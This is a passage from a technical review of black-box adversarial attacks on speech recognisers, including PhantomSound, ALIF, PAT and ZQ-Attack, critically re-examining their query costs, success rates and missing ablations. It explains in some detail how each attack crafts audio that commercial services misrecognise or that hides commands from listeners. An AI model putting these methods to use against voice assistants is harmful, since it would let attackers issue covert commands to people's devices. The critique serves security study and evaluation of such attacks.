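A third attack, TAINT, suggests that phonetic fragments may not be necessary for a query count similar to PhantomSound's. Cheng and colleagues list it in their comparison of earlier work as a targeted attack, designed for internet telephone calls, that takes 1,500 queries per example without access to confidence scores. They describe it as a gradient-estimation method that alters the waveform directly. The list doesn't give TAINT's success rate or noise level, which would have to be comparable to PhantomSound's for the similar query counts to mean much.

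### Where the savings of 93.1 and 65.5 per cent come from

The two percentages are savings in money compared with Devil's Whisper, the attack that trains a surrogate. Guo and colleagues assume that training the surrogate takes 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each, or 625 minutes of audio. The surrogate covers ten phrases, so each phrase accounts for 62.5 minutes. Testing about 100 candidate examples of six seconds each adds 10 minutes, for a total of 72.5 minutes per phrase.

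PhantomSound's queries last one second, so 300 of them amount to 5 minutes of audio and 1,500 to 25 minutes. The savings are

$$1-\frac{5}{72.5} = 93.1\%, \qquad 1-\frac{25}{72.5} = 65.5\%.$$

The price per minute cancels out, which is why the percentages are the same for all four services. At the 2.4 cents a minute that the paper lists for Google, an example costs $1.74 with Devil's Whisper, $0.12 with untargeted PhantomSound and $0.60 with targeted PhantomSound. (This price is 40 times the one in the paper's introduction.)

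Devil's Whisper needs 250 queries, 150 per phrase for its surrogate and 100 for testing, which is fewer than PhantomSound needs for either an untargeted or a targeted attack. PhantomSound is cheaper only because its clips are shorter. The 93.1 per cent figure also compares an untargeted attack with a targeted one, so part of the saving comes from choosing an easier goal.

The saving for targeted attacks depends heavily on the assumptions. The paper's text gives about 2,000 queries for the targeted attack, but the calculation uses 25 minutes, which corresponds to 1,500 queries.

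| Assumption for PhantomSound | Audio per targeted success | Saving against 72.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 queries of one second | 25 minutes | 65.5% |
| 2,000 queries of one second | 33 minutes | 54% |
| 1,500 queries, 68% success | 37 minutes | 49% |
| 1,500 queries of 1.5 seconds, 68% success | 55 minutes | 24% |

The last row matters because a three-word command probably takes longer than a second to say. However, the last two rows include PhantomSound's failures but count no failures for Devil's Whisper. Guo and colleagues list Devil's Whisper at 100 per cent success in one table and at 4 out of 10 on Amazon's service in another, and it succeeded in only 54 per cent of attempts when Zheng and colleagues reran it. At that rate, Devil's Whisper would take 134 minutes per success, and PhantomSound's 37 minutes would be 73 per cent less.

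Once a surrogate exists, each additional example for one of its ten phrases requires only 10 minutes of audio for testing. An attacker who made $n$ examples would submit $625 + 10n$ minutes of audio with Devil's Whisper and $25n$ with targeted PhantomSound. Devil's Whisper would therefore require less audio in total for 42 or more examples, provided that the service does not change in the meantime.

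This cost comparison assumes that providers bill by the second. If a provider charged for at least 15 seconds per request, PhantomSound's 1,500 short queries would be billed as 375 minutes and the surrogate attack as 87.5 minutes, making PhantomSound more than four times as expensive.

### DeepSpeech and the missing ablation

The most controlled comparison in the paper uses two open-source recognisers, DeepSpeech 1 and 2. Guo and colleagues ran four attacks on the same ten commands to make untargeted examples, and required the same distortion from each attack.

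| Attack | Attacker sees | DeepSpeech 1 | DeepSpeech 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box attack | Gradients | 90 | 75 |
| Score-based gradient estimation | Scores | 206 | 197 |
| PhantomSound | Transcript | 185 | 226 |
| Boundary Attack, started from noise | Transcript | Never finished | Never finished |

PhantomSound succeeded on all ten commands. Compared with the score-based attack, it needed 10 per cent fewer queries on DeepSpeech 1 and 15 per cent more on DeepSpeech 2. Because there were only ten commands and no measure of how much the counts varied, the two attacks are best treated as about equal. That is a good result for an attack with less information, though it is less surprising given the idealised calculation for Sign-OPT, in which access to scores improved the gradient estimate only slightly.

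Guo and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the speech fragments and the repeated use of each gradient estimate both work well. The table doesn't establish this, because PhantomSound differs from each of the other attacks in several ways at once. An ablation would test each component by removing only that component. The paper has no run that starts from fragments but uses each gradient estimate once, and none that starts from something else and reuses the estimates.

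The Boundary Attack's failure doesn't isolate the effect of PhantomSound's starting point, because the two attacks also search differently. The Boundary Attack takes random steps instead of estimating gradients.

Based on the query counts, the first stage may matter more than the second. PhantomSound averaged 185 queries on the DeepSpeech recordings. If it used 100 of those to add fragments, as in the tests on commercial services, 85 were left for everything else. At 30 queries per estimate, that is enough for only two gradient estimates and a few steps, so reusing an estimate couldn't save many queries. The fragments, or simply the ease with which loud added sound changes a one-word transcript, would then explain most of the result.

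The smallest experiment that could separate the two components has four versions of the attack:

| Starting point | Each estimate used once | Each estimate reused |
|---|---|---|
| Sound without speech | Neither component | Reuse only |
| Speech fragments | Fragments only | PhantomSound |

All four would attack the same recordings and stop at the same loudness. The sound without speech should match the fragments in length, energy and frequencies, because a difference in results could otherwise come from loudness or pitch rather than speech. One way to make this sound is to scramble a fragment's timing while keeping the strength of each frequency, which turns a vowel into a hum or hiss. The version that uses each estimate once should still choose its step length with a line search, as the original Sign-OPT does.

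A third starting point would test phonetic guidance more directly by using labelled phonemes from the target phrase, placed where they belong, instead of randomly cut clips. If the phonemes did no better than random clips, the benefit would come from adding speech in general, not from knowing which sound to add.

The experiment would not need to be large. Suppose the ratio between two versions' query counts varies from recording to recording with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. Detecting a 20 per cent saving with 80 per cent probability at the usual 5 per cent significance level then takes

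$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.5^2}{(\ln 0.8)^2} \approx 39$$

recordings. Four versions, 40 recordings and 300 queries per search come to 48,000 queries, about as many as Guo and colleagues used for their 148 examples. On DeepSpeech, which anyone can run on their own computer, the queries would be free.

### Short commands and changing services

Nearly all the evidence comes from phrases of one to three words. A short phrase gives the recogniser's language model little context for correcting a damaged sound, and a single added fragment covers much of the recording. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could not substantially change very long sentences. They suggest adding fragments over more rounds, which would take more queries, but they did not test how the number of queries grows with length.

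An attacker could also save queries by using one perturbation on many recordings. Guo and colleagues took four perturbations made for one man's voice and added them to recordings of the same words by 100 other speakers. The transcript changed for 98 per cent of the men and 74 per cent of the women. The attacker's chosen transcript appeared more than half the time for men but less than 40 per cent of the time for women. The researchers did not test other sounds of equal loudness for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the untargeted result is specific to these perturbations. The examples also worked in many cases when played through loudspeakers, more often in untargeted attacks than in targeted ones.

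The query counts were measured on the services as they were in 2023 or earlier. Providers have had three years to replace their models, and a change in how readily a service returns an empty transcript could alter the number of queries the first stage needs, even if the recogniser were no more accurate. A rerun would therefore test the current services as well as check the old result. When Cheng and colleagues published ALIF in 2024, they did not provide such a check, because their comparison of query counts included Occam, Devil's Whisper and TAINT, but not PhantomSound.

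## ALIF: searching in a speech synthesiser's linguistic representation

ALIF, short for "adversarial linguistic features", starts from speech that the recogniser already transcribes as the attacker wants and distorts it until people can hardly make out the words. Cheng and colleagues presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They distort a speech synthesiser's numerical representation of the text, before the synthesiser turns it into sound, and report that one adversarial example takes about 35 queries. PhantomSound needs about 1,500 for a chosen transcript, but it solves a different problem, which is much harder for a search that can use only the recogniser's transcripts.

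### Changing the representation of the text

Tacotron 2, the synthesiser ALIF uses, works in three stages. An encoder turns the text into a linguistic embedding, a table with one row of numbers for each letter. A decoder turns the embedding into a mel spectrogram with 80 frequency bands and signals at each step whether the utterance has ended. A vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform.

ALIF adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the embedding $E$ of the target text between the first two stages, so the decoder receives $E + \delta$. The entry $\delta_{ij}$ is the change to number $j$ in the row of letter $i$. The attacker limits the size of the perturbation, measured by its largest entry.

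Each row corresponds to a letter, not a phoneme. In "take a picture", the final e of "take" has its own row although it is silent. The encoder mixes each letter with its neighbours, so a row also carries some information about how the letter sounds in that word. But unlike in Kenansville's phoneme experiment, the attacker doesn't choose a particular sound. ALIF changes all the rows at once, and its only phonetic guidance comes from what the synthesiser learned in training.

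The embedding is not a very small space to search either. Tacotron 2 normally uses 512 numbers per character, so the 14 characters of "take a picture" (including spaces) give 7,168 numbers, a little under half the 16,000 samples in a second of audio. In the idealised calculation for Sign-OPT, halving the number of dimensions halves the queries needed for an equally good gradient estimate, but that would not bring thousands of queries down to 35.

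### Following a path and checking the transcript

The saving comes from the loss function, which Cheng and colleagues define as

$$L(\delta) = -\,\text{MSE}\big(\text{Blur}(D(E+\delta)),\, D(E)\big) + L_{\text{gate}}(\delta).$$

$D$ is the decoder's spectrogram, and MSE is the mean squared error between the distorted and clean spectrograms. Because of the minus sign, lowering the loss drives the two apart. $L_{\text{gate}}$ penalises changes to the decoder's end signal, which keeps the length of the audio roughly constant. The blurring step weakens the lower frequency bands, can silence the lowest, and can add random noise.

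Every term in this loss comes from the synthesiser, which runs on the attacker's own computer. The attacker can therefore compute exact gradients without sending a single query. One run goes as follows:

1. Encode the target text and set $\delta$ to zero.
2. Decode $E + \delta$, blur the spectrogram, and use the gradient of the loss to update $\delta$.
3. If the loss is the lowest so far, turn the blurred spectrogram into audio and submit it.
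4. If the transcript matches the target exactly, keep this audio as the current result.
5. Repeat from step 2 for up to 50 rounds, or stop earlier if $\delta$ exceeds its limit.

A run takes at most 50 queries. The average is lower because some rounds do not reduce the loss and some runs reach the limit early.

The next $\delta$ is the same whether the recogniser returns the right text or the wrong one, so the transcript never influences the direction of the search. The queries only determine which point to keep on a path the synthesiser has already fixed. Kenansville's queries have the same limited role.

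Cheng and colleagues observe that transcripts drift further from the target as the perturbation grows. If that held at every step, a binary search would find the last working point among 50 in six queries instead of 35. Their lower-query variant skips the search, runs all the rounds and submits only the final audio.

### Success rates and the ten runs behind them

Cheng and colleagues tested 12 short phrases on four commercial services with seven settings of the blurring step. The table averages over the settings.

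| Service | Success, up to 50 queries per run | Average queries per run | Success, one query per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99% | 33 | 37% |
| Microsoft | 81% | 36 | 31% |
| iFlytek | 88% | 36 | 23% |
| Tencent | 98% | 33 | 42% |
| All four | 91% | 35 | 33% |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise a success rate of 95.8 per cent, or 46 of 48 attempts across the four services. This was the best result among seven settings; two settings reached it, and the worst produced 42 successes. At the reviewers' request, Cheng and colleagues later tested 20 more phrases with a single setting, and succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts with up to 50 queries and in 20 of 80 with one. The high success rate therefore doesn't depend on the first 12 phrases.

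The query count needs a larger correction. For each phrase, Cheng and colleagues generated ten examples and selected the best, so a phrase took about 350 queries. (All ten runs start from $\delta = 0$, so they presumably differ because of random elements in the blurring and the synthesiser.) The paper doesn't report how often a single run succeeds. If the runs were independent and every phrase equally difficult, a success rate $p$ per run would give

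$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.958, \qquad p \approx 0.27.$$

The true rate could be much higher, since "best" may mean the least intelligible of several working examples. But someone making one run of 35 queries could not count on 95.8 per cent. The one-query variant likewise took ten queries per phrase to succeed a third of the time.

This also affects the paper's claimed 97.7 per cent improvement over Devil's Whisper, which compares 35 queries with 1,500. With 350 queries, the improvement is 77 per cent. Because Devil's Whisper spreads its 1,500 queries over ten phrases, it needs about 250 per phrase including tests, fewer than the 350 in ALIF's ten runs.

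### Why the count does not compare with PhantomSound's

PhantomSound solves the usual targeted problem, in which the smallest perturbation is the best. ALIF begins with clean synthesised speech $a_t$ of the target text $t$ itself, and looks for audio $a$ that is as different from it as possible:

$$\max_a \; \text{distance}(a, a_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(a)=t.$$

A PhantomSound example is meant to sound like "turn right" to a listener while the recogniser returns "turn left", whereas an ALIF example is meant to sound like stuttering noise. Before distortion, the ALIF audio was speech of exactly the words the recogniser returns, so the output isn't wrong in the ordinary sense. The attack instead breaks the assumption that people nearby would recognise a command too.

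The ALIF attacker thus has a valid solution before the first query, the undistorted command, whereas PhantomSound has to find one. An ALIF query count is meaningful only alongside a measure of how unintelligible the result is, just as a PhantomSound count needs a measure of how loud the added sound is. The two measures have no common scale, so Cheng and colleagues leave perturbation size out of their comparison with earlier attacks, but they still compare query counts.

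The different goal also means that a good recogniser can help the attack rather than hinder it, because ALIF works only if the target can transcribe badly damaged speech. Cheng and colleagues mixed noise into 200 LibriSpeech sentences and sent them to five services. Amazon's was fairly robust to the noise and Google's was the most sensitive. This matches their experience with the attack, as they easily made examples for Amazon's service but could not make good ones for Google's. They suggest that more robust recognisers may be more vulnerable to ALIF. Five services are too few to establish the relationship, but it follows from ALIF's design. The failure on Google's service also means that the 91 per cent figure covers only services on which the attack worked well. PhantomSound did produce examples on Google's service, though with more queries than elsewhere.

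### The swarm version and its 400 queries

For audio that has to survive playback through a loudspeaker, Cheng and colleagues replace the gradient with particle swarm optimisation. Twenty candidate perturbations, called particles, move through the embedding space. Particle $i$ has a position $x_i$ and a velocity $v_i$, which change after every round:

$$v_i \leftarrow w\,v_i + c_1 r_1\,(p_i - x_i) + c_2 r_2\,(g - x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + v_i.$$

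Here $p_i$ is the best position this particle has visited, and $g$ is the best position any particle has visited. The weights $w$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed, while $r_1$ and $r_2$ are redrawn at random between 0 and 1 for each update. Each particle therefore moves partly towards its own best position and partly towards the swarm's.

A candidate counts only if the recogniser returns the target text both for the audio as it is and for the audio with white noise added. The noise roughly simulates the interference that playback adds. Otherwise, the candidate's loss is infinite. With twenty particles, ten rounds and two queries per particle in each round, the search takes $20 \times 10 \times 2 = 400$ queries. This is close to the 350 that the gradient version takes for ten runs, although here the transcripts do guide the search.

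All particles start at zero, so the first 40 queries redundantly test the same unperturbed embedding. After that, each particle uses the same $r_1$ and $r_2$ for all its coordinates, so every position it can reach is a weighted sum of the swarm's 20 random starting velocities. This saves queries by limiting the search to a space of at most 20 dimensions, out of several thousand. Such a small space is enough because many different distortions serve the attacker's purpose, though 20 random directions would be very unlikely to contain a perturbation that turns one phrase into another particular phrase.

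The swarm found working audio in 68 per cent of cases, averaged over 14 settings and the same four services. After playback and recording, the figure was 54 per cent, counting a case as a success if one of three recordings gave the right text. The 81.3 per cent (39 of 48) that Cheng and colleagues give in their conclusion is again from the best setting.

### Do synthesis and recognition share a linguistic space?

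Cheng and colleagues give a theoretical reason for searching in the embedding rather than the waveform. Real speech occupies a small part of the space of possible waveforms, and a recogniser learns to separate texts within a compact representation of that part. Changing the waveform affects this representation only indirectly, which makes the search inefficient. Synthesis is the reverse of recognition, and both link sounds to linguistic units, so the synthesiser's embedding should largely overlap with the space that contains the recogniser's decision boundary. Changing the embedding should therefore affect the transcript more directly.

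The first part of the argument rests on a theory of image classifiers from Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*. In this theory, natural images lie near a thin sheet, or manifold, in the much larger space of all possible images. Early in training, the boundary between two classes moves very close to this sheet. It later forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. A tiny step at right angles to the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary, and the perturbation looks like random noise because it points away from all natural images.

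This theory fits ALIF poorly. Shamir and colleagues describe the boundary as a surface in the input space of pixels, not in a separate, lower-dimensional space, and they consider only classifiers with two classes. The short path across the boundary also leads off the sheet. Applied to speech, the theory would explain why tiny changes to a waveform can alter a transcript, but it gives no reason to expect that searching among a synthesiser's outputs would cross the boundary sooner, and ALIF is designed not to cross it anyway.

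As evidence that synthesis and recognition overlap, Cheng and colleagues cite their own results and earlier attacks that used synthesised commands. Those attacks show that recognisers can transcribe synthetic speech, which people can also do. The paper does not compare Tacotron 2's embedding with a recogniser's internal values, and commercial services would not allow such a comparison. A simpler test would have been to run the same loop with the perturbation applied directly to the spectrogram or waveform and see whether the audio becomes equally unintelligible before the transcript fails, but the paper does not report this test. Its only test of separate components measures what people understand, a gap the reviewers also noted.

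A later experiment comes nearer to this comparison. Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, introduced GATAS, which searches the embedding of another synthesiser, StyleTTS 2. Here the rows do belong to phonemes. Each phoneme has a weight $\kappa_i$ between 0 and 1 that mixes its row $h_i$ with a row of random noise $n_i$:

$$h_i' = (1-\kappa_i)\,h_i + \kappa_i\,n_i.$$

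A sentence with 30 phonemes has only 30 numbers to adjust, instead of 15,360. GATAS has the opposite aim to ALIF's. It is an untargeted method that tests recognisers by searching for speech that still sounds natural to people but produces a wrong transcript. In one case, the recogniser transcribed "a grand season for hikes" as "a grand Caesar for Heiks".

Wilbrand Peña and colleagues ran the same evolutionary search twice on 100 sentences against Whisper tiny, once in the embedding and once by mixing noise into the waveform. A search stopped when the transcript had lost at least half of the sentence's content words and the audio scored at least 3.5 on PESQ, or after 10,000 queries. The embedding search used 5,067 queries on average, 28 per cent fewer than the waveform search's 7,039. Almost all searches in both versions changed the transcript in some way.

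Searching a synthesiser's representation can save queries with the optimiser held constant, but the saving is modest and partly due to the stopping rule. Noise in a waveform lowers the PESQ score directly, whereas a synthesiser tends to produce clean speech whatever its input. Ten listeners rated the sound quality of GATAS examples at 4.81 out of 5 and the waveform examples at 1.24. The experiment shows that the embedding is a better place to look for natural-sounding errors. It doesn't show that the embedding lies closer to the recogniser's decision boundary, and it is of little use for judging ALIF, whose audio is meant to sound bad.

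Work on speaker recognition also suggests that any overlap needs measuring. Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scores Know Bob's Voice* that searching an existing synthesiser's smaller space soon stopped making progress, and that the space also had to match the target system's features.

### Survival after model updates

Cheng and colleagues also claim that ALIF's examples keep working after the recogniser changes. On 1 October 2022, they had between 50 and 100 working examples for each service. When they retested these examples on 1 January 2023, all still worked on Amazon's service, 94 per cent on Tencent's, 92 per cent on Microsoft's and 74 per cent on iFlytek's. Three more tests over the next 15 days gave the same figures.

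Cheng and colleagues did not store examples from Occam or another waveform attack and test them on the same dates, so it is unclear whether those would have done worse. It is also unclear which providers changed their models in those three months. ALIF's perfect score on Amazon's service could mean that its examples kept working after an update or that there was no update. Some examples stopped working on the other services, including about one in four on iFlytek's, which suggests that something did change there.

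Cheng and colleagues also took examples that worked on the companies' transcription services and tested them on the same companies' subtitling services. Five of ten worked on Microsoft's and five of eleven on iFlytek's. These services probably use related models, so the results suggest that a moderate change of model can make about half of the examples fail.

Cheng and colleagues' explanation for the durability, that ALIF keeps its examples as far from the decision boundary as its constraints allow, is also doubtful. The loss rewards distance from the clean command, and they observe that more distortion brings the transcript closer to failing. The algorithm then keeps the last audio that still worked, which is the example nearest to the boundary on the search path, although the limit on $\delta$ may stop the search some way short of the boundary.

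A simpler reason the attack survives model updates is that its audio still contains the target words. Providers update their models to recognise speech better, including noisy speech, so an update should often preserve or even improve the transcription of a distorted command. A waveform attack that makes the recogniser transcribe one phrase as another lacks this advantage, because a better recogniser should return the phrase that people hear.

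### What listeners understood

ALIF's transcripts are correct from the start, so its main result is the loss of intelligibility to human listeners. Cheng and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to transcribe 32 examples and rate them from 0 (completely incomprehensible) to 4 (completely understandable).

| Listeners | Average rating | Character error rate | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 non-native speakers | 0.77 | 79% | 88% |
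| 5 native speakers | 1.70 | 45% | 55% |
| All 20 | 1.00 | 71% | 80% |

Native speakers did much better than the overall average, with a word error rate of 55 per cent. The commands were only a few words long, so a listener who caught half the words could well have guessed the rest. The study also lacks a control with clean synthesised speech, which would show how many of the errors came from the listeners' English rather than from the attack.

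Several of the paper's reviewers found the samples "easily intelligible", and the published review concludes that the evidence does not settle whether people can understand them. The reviewers may have known the phrases beforehand, which makes distorted speech much easier to follow, but people who use the same few commands every day might also know what to expect.

A smaller test with five phrases examined the parts of the method separately. Perturbing the embedding alone gave an average rating of 2.09, while all the blurring steps together gave 3.03. Perturbing the embedding therefore obscures the speech more than blurring does, which supports applying the distortion there. However, native speakers still gave the embedding-only audio a rating of 2.84, close to "most parts are understandable". The main listening test used a different blurring setting from the two that reached 95.8 per cent,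 so no single setting has both the best success rate and full intelligibility results.

Earlier attacks with the same goal would have made a closer comparison than Occam or Devil's Whisper. In *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) obscured commands using only signal processing. Many recognisers keep only the strength of each frequency in a short window and discard its phase, the timing of the wave within the window. Reversing the samples in a window leaves those strengths unchanged but makes the sound jagged and hard to understand. The method uses no gradient or synthesiser and worked on all 12 systems tested, seven of them commercial. Cheng and colleagues cite this work but leave it out of their table of query counts.

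*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) describes a repeat of two such attacks, including the one from 2019. Newer recognisers resisted them better, and none of the tested models could transcribe the version with randomised phases. People could also partly understand the other attack's commands, which were supposed to be unintelligible. ALIF distorts speech differently, so it need not fail in the same way, but its success rates were measured on services as they were in 2022 and early 2023.

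## Phoneme-length noise and spoken starting points that need no queries

ALIF searches on the attacker's own computer and uses the target's transcripts only to choose which result to keep. An attacker can also do without those transcripts by making the adversarial example entirely on local models and relying on transfer to the target. Two such attacks use the structure of speech. PAT ("phonemic adversarial attack") is untargeted and repeats a very short noise throughout a recording. ZQ-Attack ("zero-query") is targeted and starts from a quiet recording of the chosen phrase, mixed into a song.

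### Training a noise on a few clips

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World*, looked for one noise that disrupts almost any recording. They reason that all speech consists of the same few dozen phonemes, so a noise that works against phonemes should work against every sentence. Their noise $\delta_p$ is short, so the attacker repeats it to cover the recording. Covering a 10-second clip takes 50 copies of a 0.2-second noise.

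The attacker trains the noise on a surrogate, DeepSpeech 2, with full access to its gradients. Training starts from random values and pushes the transcript of the noisy audio away from that of the clean audio. A limit on each sample keeps the noise quiet.

PAT differs from ordinary training in how it chooses the clips and where it places the noise. To choose clips, the attacker calculates each clip's phoneme density, the number of phonemes per second, and keeps clip $x$ if

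$$\left|\,D - \frac{\text{phonemes in } x}{\text{length of } x}\,\right| \le \alpha,$$

where $D$ is the average density of the whole collection. From the clips that pass, the attacker takes the longest and loudest, ten or fewer. Suppose the average is 12 phonemes per second. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value in the experiments, a 15-second clip passes if it contains between 177 and 183 phonemes.

Wang and colleagues describe these clips as rich in phonemic features, but phoneme density is really a measure of speaking rate. It counts sounds without regard to which sounds they are, so a clip that repeats the word "banana" can have the same density as one that contains all 44 English phonemes. The rule therefore selects people who speak at an average speed. (The software cited for the count converts written text into phonemes, so the numbers probably come from the transcripts rather than the audio.)

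To place the noise, the attacker shifts it a little in every round of training. In round $n$, the attacker cuts a stretch as long as the clip out of the repeated noise, starting at $n\beta$:

$$\mathcal{A}_n(x, \delta_p, \beta) = \text{clip}\big(\delta_p \oplus \delta_p \oplus \cdots,\; [\,n\beta,\; n\beta + l_x\,]\big).$$

Here $\oplus$ joins two pieces of noise end to end, and $l_x$ is the length of the clip. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.77, probably as a share of the noise's length, which makes each shift 0.154 seconds for a 0.2-second noise. A speech sound one second into the clip then lines up with the point 0.154 seconds into the noise in the first round, 0.108 seconds in the second and 0.062 seconds in the third. Without the shift, it would line up with the same point every time, and the noise might end up working only at that alignment.

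### Where PAT's speed comes from

Wang and colleagues compared PAT with two earlier universal attacks, TUAP and CUAP, and with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which was not designed to produce one noise for many recordings. They tested all four on DeepSpeech 2 with LibriSpeech recordings, for which the CER was 7 per cent without added noise.

| Attack | Training time | Noise level | Success rate | CER |
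|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 156 minutes | −20 dB | 6% | 17% |
| TUAP | 187 minutes | −33 dB | 6% | 18% |
| CUAP | 575 minutes | −33 dB | 49% | 59% |
| PAT | 14 minutes | −33 dB | 87% | 83% |

The paper's main text does not define success, but a single wrong letter is evidently not enough. Carlini and Wagner's noise more than doubled the CER but counted as successful on only 6 per cent of recordings.

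The −33 dB noise level probably compares peak values, as in Carlini and Wagner's work, so the SNR may be lower than 33 dB. Speech reaches its peak only briefly, while the noise can stay near its limit throughout. If the speech peaks at five times its typical amplitude, the SNR could be as low as 19 dB.

An ablation tested the two main steps separately and together:

| Clip selection | Sliding noise | Training time | Success rate | CER |
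|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 557 minutes | 14% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 14 minutes | 39% | 50% |
| No | Yes | 557 minutes | 40% | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 14 minutes | 87% | 83% |

Without clip selection, PAT took almost as long as CUAP. Almost all of its speed advantage therefore comes from training on a few clips, which competing methods could presumably do too.

Using fewer clips also made the noise more effective, with or without sliding. This is surprising, because more varied training data normally helps a noise work on new recordings. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small set prevents the noise from overfitting to phonemic features. The ablation cannot show whether phoneme density matters, because it has no run with equally few clips chosen at random. In another test, performance stayed fairly stable as $\alpha$ rose from near zero to 2, which suggests that density matters little, although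 the best results came at low values. With an average of 12 phonemes per second, $\alpha = 2$ would admit anyone who speaks at 10 to 14 phonemes per second.

Wang and colleagues also tried 30 noise lengths, from 0.05 to 1.5, and 0.20 worked best. They give no unit in the text, but it is presumably seconds. At a conversational pace, 0.2 seconds covers about two phonemes, or roughly a syllable, rather than a single phoneme.

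Apart from any connection to phonemes, a short noise has the advantage of fewer values to train. At 16 kHz, a 0.2-second noise has 3,200 values, while a noise that covers a 10-second clip without repeating has 160,000. Repeating the short noise may also help, because Wang and colleagues point out that the repetition leaves a strong regular pattern in the spectrogram, which could itself mislead a recogniser.

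### Do recognisers share phonemic weak points?

If PAT's noise exploits features common to all speech, it should also work on other recognisers. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the noise trained on DeepSpeech 2 to recordings for two newer models, Wav2Vec and its compact relative SEW.

| Recogniser | PAT success | PAT CER | CUAP success | CUAP CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2 (used for training) | 87% | 83% | 49% | 59% |
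| SEW | 31% | 44% | 11% | 25% |
| Wav2Vec | 9% | 19% | 2% | 9% |

PAT transferred better than its rivals but lost most of its effect. The weakest rival left the CER at 4 per cent on Wav2Vec and 9 per cent on SEW, so the rates on clean audio are probably close to those values. If so, PAT raised the CER by about 15 percentage points on Wav2Vec and 35 on SEW, compared with 76 on DeepSpeech 2.

The phonemes in the recordings were the same for all three recognisers, so the results suggest that recognisers differ greatly in which disturbances of those phonemes they can tolerate. An attacker who trains this noise without access to the target would fail on most recordings, even though untargeted attacks are easier than targeted ones.

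Two further tests support the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues applied the noise trained on LibriSpeech to recordings of TED talks, its success rate on DeepSpeech 2 fell from 87 to 33 per cent, although the talks contain the same English phonemes. On Common Voice recordings, the success rate was 70 per cent, barely above CUAP's 66. The noise also lowered the accuracy of a speaker-identification model from 87.5 to 21 per cent. But CUAP and TUAP, which don't use phonemes, lowered it to 30 per cent, so most of that drop does not depend on PAT's design.

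### Starting from the spoken phrase

ZQ-Attack begins with much more of the target's speech. Fang, Zhang and colleagues, who describe it in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, synthesise the target phrase $t$ and add it to a song $x$. They then look for the lowest volume at which every one of their surrogates still returns the phrase. If $x_t^{(i)}$ is the spoken phrase placed at position $i$ in the song, the starting volume is

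$$\mu^* = \min_i \; \min\{\mu : f_j(x + \mu\,x_t^{(i)}) = t \text{ for every surrogate } f_j\}.$$

The search raises the volume in small steps at each position and abandons a position once the volume exceeds that of the best position so far. The volume it finds resembles the distance $g(\theta)$ in Sign-OPT, but the direction is a recording of the phrase, and all the tests run on local models.

The surrogates are small versions of four public recognisers. Two rely on convolutions, which pick up local patterns in the spectrogram, and two are based on transformers, which also relate distant parts of a recording. An ordinary attack on several models averages their gradients. ZQ-Attack instead goes through the surrogates one after another, in a new random order each round. For surrogate $j$, it computes

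$$\delta_j = \delta_0 - a \cdot \frac{1}{j}\sum_{k=0}^{j-1} \nabla L(\delta_k;\, f_j),$$

where $\delta_0$ is the perturbation at the start of the round and $a$ is the step size. (The full version also adds a little random noise to each $\delta_k$.) The first surrogate provides an ordinary gradient step. The second provides two gradients, one at the original perturbation and one at the version already adjusted for the first surrogate, and the attack averages them. Each step therefore takes account of changes that suit the earlier surrogates. With four surrogates, a round takes $1+2+3+4 = 10$ gradients instead of four.

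At the end of the round, the attack moves $\delta_0$ part of the way towards the average of the four results. If all four surrogates return the target phrase, it stores the audio as a finished example. The loss $L$ also penalises loud changes. A separate limit keeps each sample of the perturbation in proportion to the song at that instant, so that loud passages can mask the perturbation.

### How well the examples transferred

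Fang and colleagues' attack succeeded with all ten test phrases on each of four services, from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average SNR of 21.9 dB. It also succeeded with all ten on each of 16 open-source recognisers, at 19.7 dB, and on Whisper large-v3, a 2023 model, at 23.5 dB. A further 20 phrases all worked on the four services.

A phrase counted as a success if at least one of its stored examples worked. The share of individual examples that transferred to the open-source recognisers was 65 per cent on average, and it varied widely:

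| Recogniser | Share of examples that worked |
|---|---|
| Conformer-Transducer, medium | 99% |
| Conformer-CTC, large | 92% |
| Whisper, average of four sizes | 82% |
| ContextNet, large | 56% |
| Jasper | 25% |
| Citrinet, medium | 16% |

The figure for Whisper follows from the overall average and the results for the other 12 models.

"Zero-query" therefore applies only to making the examples, and finding one that works can still take many submissions. If a share $p$ of the stored examples works, an attacker who tries them in random order needs about $1/p$ submissions. That is one or two for Whisper, six for the medium Citrinet, and nearly 40 for the hardest combination of phrase and recogniser, where 2.6 per cent of the examples worked. Fang and colleagues do not report these shares for the four commercial transcription services.

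The SNRs also seem to depend on choosing among the examples. For one phrase, the SNR is 27.78 dB on six recognisers, which suggests that each published value is for the quietest example that worked on that recogniser. An attacker would have to test several examples on the target to find that one.

Fang and colleagues found that examples worked more often on recognisers with lower word error rates, with a correlation of −0.93 among the Whisper models and −0.76 among the others. They suggest that more accurate recognisers are better at picking up subtle perturbations. Similarity between surrogate and target does not explain the pattern of transfer. The medium Citrinet was the hardest target even though a small Citrinet was among the surrogates, and Whisper was one of the easier targets even though no Whisper model was.

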